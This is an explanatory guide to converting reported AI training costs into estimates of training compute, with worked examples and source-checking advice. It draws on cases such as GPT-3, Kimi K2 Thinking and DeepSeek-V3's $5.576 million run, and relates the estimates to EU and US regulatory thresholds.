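# Converting reported training costs into training compute estimates

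## The basic conversion from dollars to operations

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so the count is a rough measure of a model's scale, and the European Union, California and New York attach legal duties to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Developers of leading models often withhold this number, but dollar figures are easier to find in executive interviews, company filings and newspaper reports. An outsider can estimate training compute from a dollar figure because the money bought time on chips whose speed is public.

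### Terms

The chips are processors built for parallel arithmetic, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A *chip-hour* is one chip occupied for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. Chip-hours measure only time. As the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, 20 GPU-days now represent more operations than they did ten years ago. Nvidia's older V100 chip can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its later H100 can perform 989 trillion.

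Those two numbers are *peak rates*. A peak rate is the most operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip can perform in a given number format, meaning the number of bits it uses to represent each number. Sixteen bits is the usual assumption for large models. Manufacturers also advertise a figure twice as high that relies on a feature called sparsity, but estimates of training compute use the figure without it. The common abbreviation "FLOPS" tends to blur the distinction between FLOP/s, which is a rate, and FLOP, which is a total.

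No large training run reaches the peak rate, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and some of the work does not divide evenly among them. *Utilization*, also called model FLOP utilization or MFU, is the share of the peak rate that goes into the arithmetic that training the model requires. *Estimation*, the method page for Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. Some of the work chips do is not counted in this share. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, and utilization excludes the repeated work.

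The remaining terms concern money. The *final training run* is the run, or runs, that directly produced the released model. A model's *development compute* is the final run plus the experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and smaller trial models that came before it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run. *Annual research compute* is everything a company spends on compute in a year, across all its models, except for serving users. The *scope* of a reported figure is the set of costs it includes.

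It also matters which price is used. The *rental price* is what a cloud provider charges for a chip-hour. For a company that owns its chips, the *ownership cost* is the value the hardware loses during that hour plus the cost of the electricity it uses. The *acquisition cost* is the up-front price of the whole cluster, which keeps most of its value after one training run.

### The identity and a round example

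The conversion is a single line of multiplication and division:

FLOP = (dollars × share spent on the final training run ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak rate × utilization

Multiplying the cost by the share excludes money spent on anything other than the final run, such as experiments or salaries. Dividing by the price converts the remaining dollars into chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts the hours into seconds, since peak rates are per second. Multiplying by the peak rate gives the operations the chips could have performed at full speed, and multiplying by utilization gives the operations used to train the model.

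Multiplying chip time by peak rate and utilization is standard practice. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models give the formula C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L the seconds of use, H the peak rate and U the utilization. N · L is the total chip time. The cost method only replaces this term with dollars divided by the price per unit of chip time, which an outsider can use without knowing N or L.

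Suppose that a developer spent $10 million, all of it on the final run, and paid $2 for each hour on an H100. (In an analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI gives $2 as the general industry trend.) The money bought 5 million chip-hours, or 18 billion chip-seconds. The H100's dense (without sparsity) 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at full speed the chips could have performed 1.78 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilization they performed about 7.1 × 10²⁴, or roughly 7.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

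The price sits below the division sign. If the developer in fact paid $4 per chip-hour, the same $10 million bought half as many chip-hours and the answer falls by half, to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Every other term enters by multiplication, so an error of a given percentage in the share, the peak rate or the utilization produces an error of the same percentage in the result. Several errors in the same direction compound:

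| Change to the round example | Effect on the answer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Price of $4 instead of $2 | × 0.5 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Half the money on the final run instead of all | × 0.5 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Utilization of 30% instead of 40% | × 0.75 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| All three changes at once | × 0.19 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

None of the three changes is extreme, but together they cut the estimate by more than 80%. Errors can also cancel, so a plausible answer is weak evidence that the inputs were right. For example, if a developer paid $2 per chip-hour and spent half the money on experiments, an estimator who assumes $4 and assigns all the money to the final run will still get the right total for that run.

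The price and the peak rate also have to be for the same chip. The Commission's guidelines list the peak rate of the A100, the generation before the H100, as about 300 trillion FLOP/s, less than a third of the H100's. Someone who divides the training cost by an A100's rental price and then multiplies by an H100's peak rate will overestimate the compute.

### The same formula in reverse

Epoch AI publishes the conversion in the other direction, from FLOP to dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, had compute estimates for models from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They wanted dollar costs to set against the research spending that both companies had disclosed when they went public. Their equation is:

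cost = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Solving it for FLOP gives the identity above, with the share set to one because Denain and Wu priced only final runs. Their chip is the H800, which has the same peak rate as the H100, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but slower memory and slower links between chips. They drew prices mostly between $1.50 and $3.00 over 50,000 simulated cases, varied utilization in the same way, and reported the spread of results.

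Compute estimates can also be converted into dollars, and some reported training costs are *derived figures* calculated this way rather than records of actual spending. Cottier and colleagues, for instance, obtained their cloud-cost figures by multiplying a historical rental price by an estimate of training chip-hours. Converting a derived figure back into FLOP adds no information, because using the original price and utilization returns the original compute estimate, while using other values distorts it.

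### Where cost ranks among the methods

The best source for training compute is a developer that reports it. Failing that, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. For a standard language model the count is short. Each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for every token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. Working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

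FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission's guidelines apply this calculation to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the calculation counts only the parameters in use. It doesn't depend on the price of the chips or their utilization.

When a developer withholds the parameters or the data but reports the hardware, Epoch AI multiplies chip time by peak rate and utilization. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model Image GPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization and arrived at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI ranks this method second because it requires assuming a utilization. The loss of accuracy is modest when the other details are reliable. For a few models where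 Epoch AI could apply both methods, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

For models with few published details, Epoch AI also estimates compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Neither Epoch AI's list of methods nor the Commission's annex includes cost. The annex describes only the counting and hardware approaches, though the Commission lets providers use any method that is accurate enough.

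A conversion from cost is best understood as the hardware method without the number of chip-hours. In another of the Commission's examples, a language model's documentation reports 370,000 hours on H100s, and the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% utilization. Suppose the developer had disclosed only a bill of $740,000. A reader who guessed $2 per chip-hour would recover the 370,000 hours exactly, but one who guessed $3 would get 247,000 hours and about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, with no way to tell from the bill which guess was right. The cost method has all the uncertainties of the hardware method, plus those of the price and the share, so it is best kept for models whose developers disclose neither the design nor the hardware. Where some of those details are known, a cost figure is still useful as a check on them.

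### Who uses such estimates

People who track the growth of AI need a compute figure for each leading model, including those whose developers don't publish one. Leaving those models out would remove some of the largest training runs from the trend.

Regulators need compute estimates because several laws set thresholds in operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. California's 2025 law on frontier models, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *S.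 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, sets the same threshold. At the rates in the round example, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose compute cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. At the H100's peak rate and 40% utilization, the two thresholds coincide at a price of about $1.42 per chip-hour. At a higher price, any model over the compute threshold would also have met the cost condition, while at a lower price a model could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations without being covered.

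An outsider's estimate from dollars cannot match the precision that the Commission expects of providers, who must estimate their own compute to within 30%. Denain and Wu's price range alone changes the estimate by a factor of two. The Commission also counts some compute outside the final run, including what a developer uses to generate non-public synthetic training data, even if it discards the samples. A dollar figure can still show that a model is well above or well below a threshold. The $10 million run in the round-number example could fall on either side of the European threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, it comes to 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold, but at $1.50 and 50% it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over.

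## Establishing what was said and where the number came from

The example with round numbers took the $10 million as given. Published cost figures come from interviews, social media posts and news stories, often after several writers have retold them. Some turn out to be another person's compute estimate converted into dollars, and converting those back into compute adds no new information. An estimator should therefore find where a figure came from before doing any arithmetic.

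### The original words

News reports can change a speaker's wording within a day. On 11 November 2025 Yang Zhilin, chief executive of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered a question on Reddit about what its newest model had cost to train. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quoted Yang as saying that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". Zhang (2025) quoted him differently, as saying that training cost "includes exploration, failed experiments, and endless iteration". Both articles are dated 12 November. Only Lv's version gives any idea of proportion, so an estimator deciding how much money went to the final training run would need to check the Reddit thread to see whether Yang said "a major part".

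The question matters too, because if an interviewer asks whether a model cost $100 million and the executive answers that it cost more, the interviewer chose the number. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost over $100 million, but quotes only the words "more than", so a reader of that article can't tell who brought up the figure.

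The next step is to identify which model the figure refers to. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation published in September 2023, discusses how far AI models could grow. In it, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million, "plus or minus a factor of 2". That figure describes a class of models from several companies, so nobody can assign it to a particular one. Amodei introduced it with "by all accounts", which suggests that at least some of his information was second-hand.

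Amodei was in a better position to know when writing about Anthropic's own product. In a later essay, he put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's" and said explicitly that the claim covered only Anthropic. He was also disputing the idea that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and a low figure for Claude supported his argument. That interest doesn't make the figure false, but it is a reason to suspect that it leans low. The most likely cause would be a narrow scope, since a figure for the final run alone would be low and still true.

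### Turning wording into a range

Amodei declined to give an exact number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but "a few tens" of millions of dollars gives a range of $20 million to $90 million. "A few tens" means at least two, and above about $90 million most people would say "about a hundred million". The top of the range is 4.5 times the bottom, and the compute estimate will be at least that wide.

If the calculation needs a single central value, the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends) works better than the midpoint. For this range it is about $42 million, a factor of 2.1 from each end. The midpoint, $55 million, is a factor of 2.8 above the low end but only 1.6 below the high end, so using it would bias the estimate upward without justification.

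If a speaker says a model cost "more than $100 million", the estimated range should start at $100 million and extend only upward. A range of $100 million give or take a factor of two would run from $50 million to $200 million, and anything below $100 million contradicts the speaker. The upper end depends on who chose the number. People who pick their own round number tend to pick the largest one that is true, so an executive whose model cost $400 million would be unlikely to volunteer "more than $100 million". If the interviewer picked the number, that reasoning doesn't apply, and the upper end has to be much higher.

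| Wording | Reasonable range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "About $100 million, plus or minus a factor of 2" | $50–200 million | The speaker gave the range |
| "A few tens of millions" | $20–90 million | More than one ten, less than a hundred |
| "On the order of $1 billion" | $0.3–3 billion | Nearer to $1 billion than to $100 million or $10 billion, in ratio |
| "More than $100 million", speaker's own number | $100–200 million | A floor, with the next obvious round number as the upper end |
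| "More than $100 million", interviewer's number | $100–500 million | A floor, with little to limit the upper end |
| "Less than $10 million" | $5–10 million | A ceiling, and speakers tend to pick the lowest round number that is true |

These are judgements about how people talk, and another estimator might widen some of them. In the two "more than" rows, the dollar figure sets a minimum for compute only if all the money went to the final run. If the $100 million included salaries or abandoned experiments, the final run may have cost less.

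### Derived figures: GPT-3

Writers often give $4.6 million as the cost of training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The number came from Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li calculated it soon after the release in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post on Lambda's blog, while still waiting for OpenAI to give details of its training infrastructure.

Li started from the compute, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone can check that total by counting: six operations for each of 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens comes to 3.15 × 10²³. Li then assumed that the work ran on V100s at 28 trillion FLOP/s each. That rate is double the chip's 32-bit speed. It leaves out the V100's Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, because Li did not expect real training to get their full benefit. At 28 trillion FLOP/s a single V100 would need about 355 years. Li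 priced those years at $1.50 an hour, Lambda's own rate under a long commitment:

355 years × 365 days × 24 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.66 million

Li reported this as $4.6 million. Dividing that figure by $1.50 per chip-hour gives 3.07 million chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour and 28 trillion FLOP per second gives 3.09 × 10²³ FLOP. This is the number Li started with, slightly reduced by rounding, so converting the cost back to compute adds no new information.

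Other assumptions produce larger errors. Keeping the $1.50 price but using the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s at 30% utilization, both reasonable choices, would give about 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third too high. Carelessly applying the H100 price and speed from the round-number example would give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times too high.

Li was open about all this, writing that GPT-3 "would require" $4.6 million and giving the price in a footnote. Four years later, Meyer wrote that Lambda had suggested the model "cost over $4.6 million to train", which sounds more like a known expense. The same sentence lists 175 million parameters for GPT-3 instead of 175 billion. An estimator who used that parameter count would be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which is a good reason to check the original source even for familiar numbers.

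### Derived figures: GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2024, when Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field, gave two costs that journalists have repeated since. It put the compute used to train GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Stanford worked with Epoch AI to estimate both figures, according to ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured*, and neither came from the models' developers. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, describes the inputs as training duration, utilization, the value of the hardware and cloud rental prices.

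Several summaries of Stanford's figures dropped the word "estimated", and Stanford's own phrasing made that easy. The report introduces both figures as AI Index estimates, but the sentence that contains them applies "an estimated" only to GPT-4 and says Gemini Ultra "cost $191 million for compute". Stanford HAI's web summary calls the second figure Gemini's "price tag". *AI Trends in Depth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Gemini Ultra cost $191.4 million to train. Voronoi explains the method but then says GPT-4 "cost over $78 million". Fortune (2024) kept "estimated" for both figures.

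Dividing the $78 million by a rental price gives, at best, an approximation of the chip-hours that Stanford and Epoch AI assumed. If the resulting compute matches Epoch AI's published estimate for GPT-4, the match does not confirm either number, because both come from the same assumptions. Anyone who wants Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute can look it up directly instead of deriving it from the cost.

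There are usually signs that a cost figure was calculated rather than disclosed. The writer may use a conditional ("would cost"), describe compute as "worth" a certain sum, or give a rental price for a company that owns its chips. Precision is another sign. Executives talk in round numbers, so a figure of $191.4 million for a model whose developer has published no costs was almost certainly calculated. Two calculations can also disagree. For GPT-3, *AI Trends in Depth* repeats an AI Index estimate of $4.3 million, while Lambda's estimate is $4.6 million.

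Some derived figures are still informative. Data Center Dynamics reported that DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 training run at the equivalent of $5.6 million on rented GPUs, although the company did not rent the servers. DeepSeek knew how long its chips had run, so dividing that figure by the rental price it used gives the chip-hours it recorded. The same division for GPT-3 gives only chip-hours that depend on Li's assumption about the V100's speed.

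### An unnamed source: Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, the model the Reddit question was about, on 6 November 2025. CNBC soon reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train, coincidentally the same figure as Lambda's for GPT-3. SiliconANGLE (2025) described CNBC's source as "close to the project". The number spread widely and, according to The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025), added to the model's popularity. Moonshot did not comment at first, but Yang later wrote on Reddit that the figure "is not an official number".

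Yang's answer is weaker than a denial, because he did not call the $4.6 million figure wrong or offer another. The reason he gave, that research and experiments make up much of the cost, is an objection to the figure's scope. The figure could be roughly what the final run cost, or it could be someone's calculation. Because the source is anonymous, we can't ask which.

It is also unclear which model the source meant. SiliconANGLE attached the figure to K2 Thinking, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* reports a cost for "the Kimi K2 model" and credits it to CNBC. K2 Thinking is a variant of the earlier K2. If the figure covers only turning K2 into K2 Thinking, an estimate based on it would omit the compute used to train K2, which counts toward K2 Thinking's total.

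A person close to Moonshot had some reason to mention a small number, since an analyst quoted in The Star said that Chinese developers use falling costs to attract customers. The number can still be converted. Moonshot's team said that it uses Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak rate as the H100, so at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, $4.6 million would buy about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times GPT-3's compute for the same number of dollars, so Lv's comparison of the two costs is a poor guide to scale. A result like this is useful for checking an estimate based on the model's parameters and training data, but it is too weak to use alone.

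### Forecasts and outsiders' figures

In the 2023 conversation, Amodei also predicted that several companies would have models costing on the order of $1 billion in 2024, and that models in 2025 would cost several billion, "perhaps even $10B". In a 2024 interview, according to the Marketing AI Institute's summary, Amodei guessed that training runs then cost around $1 billion and would reach a few billion in 2025, with $10 billion possible in 2026, a year later than in the earlier prediction. Even the figure for 2024 was a guess about the industry, though Amodei had better information than most people.

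These forecasts are easy to mistake for reports of spending, partly because speakers mix the two. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled an early prediction that AI would keep improving even when models cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion to train, "which now we're getting to". A listener can't tell which of the three amounts any company had reached. The same Marketing AI Institute summary mentions ambitions for $100 billion training clusters by 2027, but that figure is the cost of acquiring a cluster rather than training a model.

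Estimating compute from a forecast cost can also be circular. Meyer's article includes an Epoch AI projection that the hardware cost of training the most expensive models could reach $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, explained that compute requirements grow fourfold each year and efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3, so costs roughly triple. Converting the projection into FLOP would therefore return the fourfold growth that Sevilla assumed. Sevilla called the $140 billion "a naive extrapolation", but people repeating the figure would probably soon drop that caveat.

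In 2026, Jeetu Patel, president and chief product officer of the networking company Cisco, said that training a frontier model now costs $3 billion to $5 billion and that a developer needs $20 billion to $30 billion in revenue to earn it back, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a short item from a Chinese financial news site. The item names no model and gives no basis for the numbers. Its headline uses only the top of Patel's range, saying that a closed model burns $5 billion and may be out of date within months. Patel also discussed the economics of frontier training in an August 2026 podcast with Bronsdon (2026), *Parenting Your AI Agents for Best Results*, which is a sensible place to look for his original words.

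Cisco sells equipment for AI data centres, so it gains when people expect training to be expensive. Estrada (2026) reported record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion in May and a higher target for AI sales. Patel may well hear about budgets from customers, but the remark gives no evidence of that. At the rate in the round-number example, $3 billion to $5 billion would buy 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no one could tell which model had used that compute, or whether the money covered one training run or a whole research programme.

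### Checklist

1. Find the recording, transcript or original post, and read the question along with the answer.
2. Write down exactly which model the speaker named. If the figure describes "frontier models" in general, don't assign it to one of them.
3. Check that someone has already spent the money. Set forecasts aside.
4. Decide whether the wording gives a floor, a ceiling or a range, and write down a low and a high value.
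5. Ask how the speaker could know, and in which direction the speaker would gain from an error.
6. Look for signs that someone calculated the figure. If an outsider did, use the compute estimate behind it instead.
7. If the source is anonymous and the company won't confirm the number, use it only to check an estimate made another way.

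## Working out which costs the figure includes

Yang Zhilin's objection to the $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking was about its scope, meaning which costs it includes. A model's reported cost can cover three weeks of extra training on an existing model or a warehouse of chips. The conversion formula accounts for scope through the share of the money spent on the final training run. An estimator sets that share by deciding which of five scopes the figure most likely has.

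| Scope | What it includes | Size relative to the final run | Share to use in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training phase | For example, reinforcement learning on an existing model | About a twentieth for DeepSeek-R1 | None: add the missing phases first |
| Final training run | Every phase that produced the released model | 1 | 1 |
| Development compute | The final run plus experiments, failed runs, evaluations and smaller models | 1.2 to 4, median 2.2 | 0.25 to 0.83, centred on 0.45 |
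| Development with staff and data | Development compute plus salaries, equity and the cost of data | About 1.7 to 8, before data | 0.13 to 0.59, centred on 0.27 |
| Acquisition cost | The up-front price of the whole cluster | 10 to 100 | None: estimate the number of chips instead |

A language model's final training run includes four phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Context extension then trains it on longer documents, supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it for answers that succeed.

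Developers divide their compute so differently that no standard factor converts the compute for one phase into the total for the whole run. Pre-training took 96% of the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, and everything after context extension took 0.2%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 hours on Nvidia H200s, of which supervised fine-tuning took 32% and RL 1.4%. The paper is unusually explicit that this list leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (experiments that remove or change one component to measure its effect). The largest entry is *continued* pre-training, meaning further training of an existing model. The list doesn't include the original training of that model, which an estimate of total training compute would have to add.

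### Development compute

The range of 1.2 to 4 comes from Cottier and colleagues, who inferred it from four pieces of evidence, all from 2022 or earlier.

OpenAI trained several smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the main one. These took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 14% of the compute for the final run, so total development compute was at least 1.14 times the final run. The true factor was almost certainly higher, since this count leaves out failed runs and other experiments. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, Cottier and colleagues estimate that 63% of the compute was spent on work other than training the largest model, which makes the total about 2.7 times the final run.

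The third case is OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, for which the cited total is "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run. This comes from a footnote in Meta's paper. *OPT* (2022) says there that ablations, baselines and downtime roughly double the "total cost". The footnote is attached to a sentence about carbon emissions, so "cost" may not mean money or compute, and it gives no breakdown. The last piece of evidence is an estimate that Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole did one unit of experimentation for every two of training. That implies a factor of 1.5, but the estimate counted retraining and tuning settings as training, so the factor relative to a single final run must be larger.

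None of these cases supports the upper end of the range, 4. Cottier and colleagues chose it because a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before committing to a final run. They then assumed a log-normal distribution with 90% of its probability between 1.2 and 4. The median of 2.2 is the geometric mean of those two limits, not an average of the cases.

The factor was also about two in a much smaller academic project. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) reports that the whole project used roughly twice its headline compute once preliminary and discarded work was included. Most of the headline compute went to training four small language models, which took at most 768 H100-hours, or about $1,500 at $2 an hour. A project of that size is weak evidence of how a leading company develops a model.

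If someone estimates that a model's development compute cost $100 million, the final run probably cost between $25 million and $83 million, with a central estimate of $45 million. A company's annual research compute is a broader category still, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of it at three companies.

### Staff and data

Some figures include staff pay as well as the cost of chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research and development staff made up 29–49% of the total development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra if equity is counted as pay, and 19–33% if it isn't.

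Cottier and colleagues had no payroll data, so they estimated staff costs from the number of contributors listed for each model. They assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of full working time on the model, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. They then multiplied by the length of the project and by annual compensation of $210,000 to $690,000, based on two salary-data websites. The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, which listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. They think that share is unusually high, partly because Google's own chips cost it less than Nvidia's would have. They also warn that equity is hard to value at a young company, as OpenAI was when it built GPT-3.

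If staff account for 29–49% of the total, compute accounts for 51–71%. Dividing the compute share by the development factor leaves between 13% and 59% of a figure that includes staff for the final run, with a middle estimate of about 27%. These shares also depend on whether the developer owns or rents its chips. Cottier and colleagues compared staff costs with the cost of owning chips, and found that renting costs about twice as much on average. For a company that rents, the same staff would make up only 17–32% of the total.

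The staff share is probably least reliable for models that were cheap to train. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in early 2025, by one outside estimate. Even at $100,000 each per year, they would have cost $15 million a year, nearly three times what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its best-known model, though they presumably worked on other models too.

Data costs are even harder to account for. Developers license text, pay people to write and grade answers, and clean what they collect. Cottier and colleagues left the cost of acquiring data out of their estimates but acknowledge that it may be significant. No factor exists for it, so when a speaker mentions data, an estimator can at best treat the staff-inclusive range as an upper limit on the final run's share of the cost.

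### The price of the cluster

The broadest figures include the full purchase price of the hardware. According to Cottier and colleagues, buying a training cluster costs one to two orders of magnitude more than the final training run at ownership cost. For GPT-4, they estimate $800 million for the cluster and $40 million for the run.

The factor varies so much because it depends mainly on how long the run lasts. In Cottier and colleagues' model, hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8% of the cluster's value and a one-month run less than 3%. The purchase price is therefore about 13 times the lost value for the three-month run and 38 times for the one-month run. The evidence is broader than for staff costs, with 40 estimates of acquisition cost, but these too are calculated from list prices and chip counts, not taken from invoices. Cottier and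 colleagues consider them accurate to within a factor of two for GPUs and a factor of four for Google's TPUs, whose cost they had to infer because Google did not sell them.

An acquisition cost should never go straight into the conversion formula, but dividing it by the installed price of one chip gives the number of chips. An estimator who can find or guess the length of the run can then multiply it by the number of chips to get chip-hours.

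### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the best-documented cost figure for a large model. DeepSeek recorded the hours that its H800 chips spent on each phase and priced them all at an assumed rental rate of $2:

| Phase | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
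| Post-training (fine-tuning and RL) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

According to the text below the table, the total covers only the "official training" of the model and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms or data. In this report's terms, this is the cost of a final training run, with one small gap. During post-training, DeepSeek taught the model to imitate the reasoning of one of its R1-series models, and the table has no entry for training that R1 model.

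The hours are consistent with the rest of the report. DeepSeek says its cluster of 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI multiplied that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens and got 2.66 million hours, which matches the table.

Counting operations provides a check that doesn't use the hours at all. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, so:

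6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this operation count by the pre-training hours gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak rate. That is an ordinary utilization for a large run, so the hours and the count are consistent. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format. The chip's peak rate is higher in that format, so utilization measured against it is lower.

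An outsider who had only the $5.576 million figure and guessed $2 per hour and 40% utilization would have estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20% too high. Most cost figures will convert less accurately. This one converts well because DeepSeek itself assumed $2 per hour and the figure covers exactly the costs that the formula needs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) assumes a lower price for compute, so it predicts a cost of only $2.9 million for DeepSeek-V3, even though its general formulas give 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, both close to the values above.

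These checks all rely on DeepSeek's reported amount of data. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* points out that outsiders can verify the model's size, since DeepSeek published the model, but not the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had understated the tokens and the hours in the same proportion, the numbers would still match.

### The dispute over the $6 million

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the V3 figure, usually rounded to $6 million, made news worldwide. Commentators compared it with the billions American companies were spending. Others replied that the figure was false.

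The most detailed reply came from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million headline figure "wrong" and compared it to quoting the price of one part as that of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them cost $944 million, and they were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Newspapers then treated these totals as competing estimates of the same cost. Deccan Herald's headline gave the cost of training DeepSeek as $1.3 billion, "not 6 mn", while its article described the $1.3 billion as capital expenditure on servers. Tom's Hardware reported $1.6 billion.

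Both sides could be right, because DeepSeek priced two months of work on 2,048 chips, while SemiAnalysis priced everything the two companies owned. If the $1.6 billion bought the 50,000 chips, each cost about $32,000, including its share of the server. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster cost $66 million, or 12 times the reported cost of the run, which is within the range that Cottier and colleagues found for acquisition costs. The full fleet was 24 times the size of the cluster, which accounts for the rest of the 287-fold gap between $5.576 million and $1.6 billion. The calculation is rough because the fleet mixed several kinds of chip, but it accounts for the whole gap without a hidden training cost.

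The other chips had other uses. Patel and colleagues themselves say the two companies shared the fleet for trading, research, training and serving users. Amodei, who runs a competitor, accepted the $6 million "at face value" and objected only to the comparison. He said AI companies everywhere own far more chips than they use for their headline models, and use the rest for research and for larger models that are not ready or that needed more than one attempt. He valued DeepSeek's chips at around $1 billion and concluded that its total spending was not vastly different from that of American companies.

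SemiAnalysis had a stronger case that the figure leaves out experiments. DeepSeek had spent months developing a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, and the $5.576 million excludes the GPU time for that work. Applying the factor of 1.2 to 4 would put V3's development compute at $7 million to $22 million. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen likewise said that the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments and was not comparable with American totals. But some critics described the figure too narrowly. Allen said that it also left out post-training, and Patel and colleagues called it the GPU cost of pre-training alone. Those descriptions fit the $5.328 million for pre-training, but the $5.576 million total includes post-training.

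Only DeepSeek's number is usable for estimating training compute. The $1.6 billion reported in headlines, at $2 per hour and 40% utilization, would give 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 350 times the count from parameters and tokens. That estimate would put the model far above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although it actually falls below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

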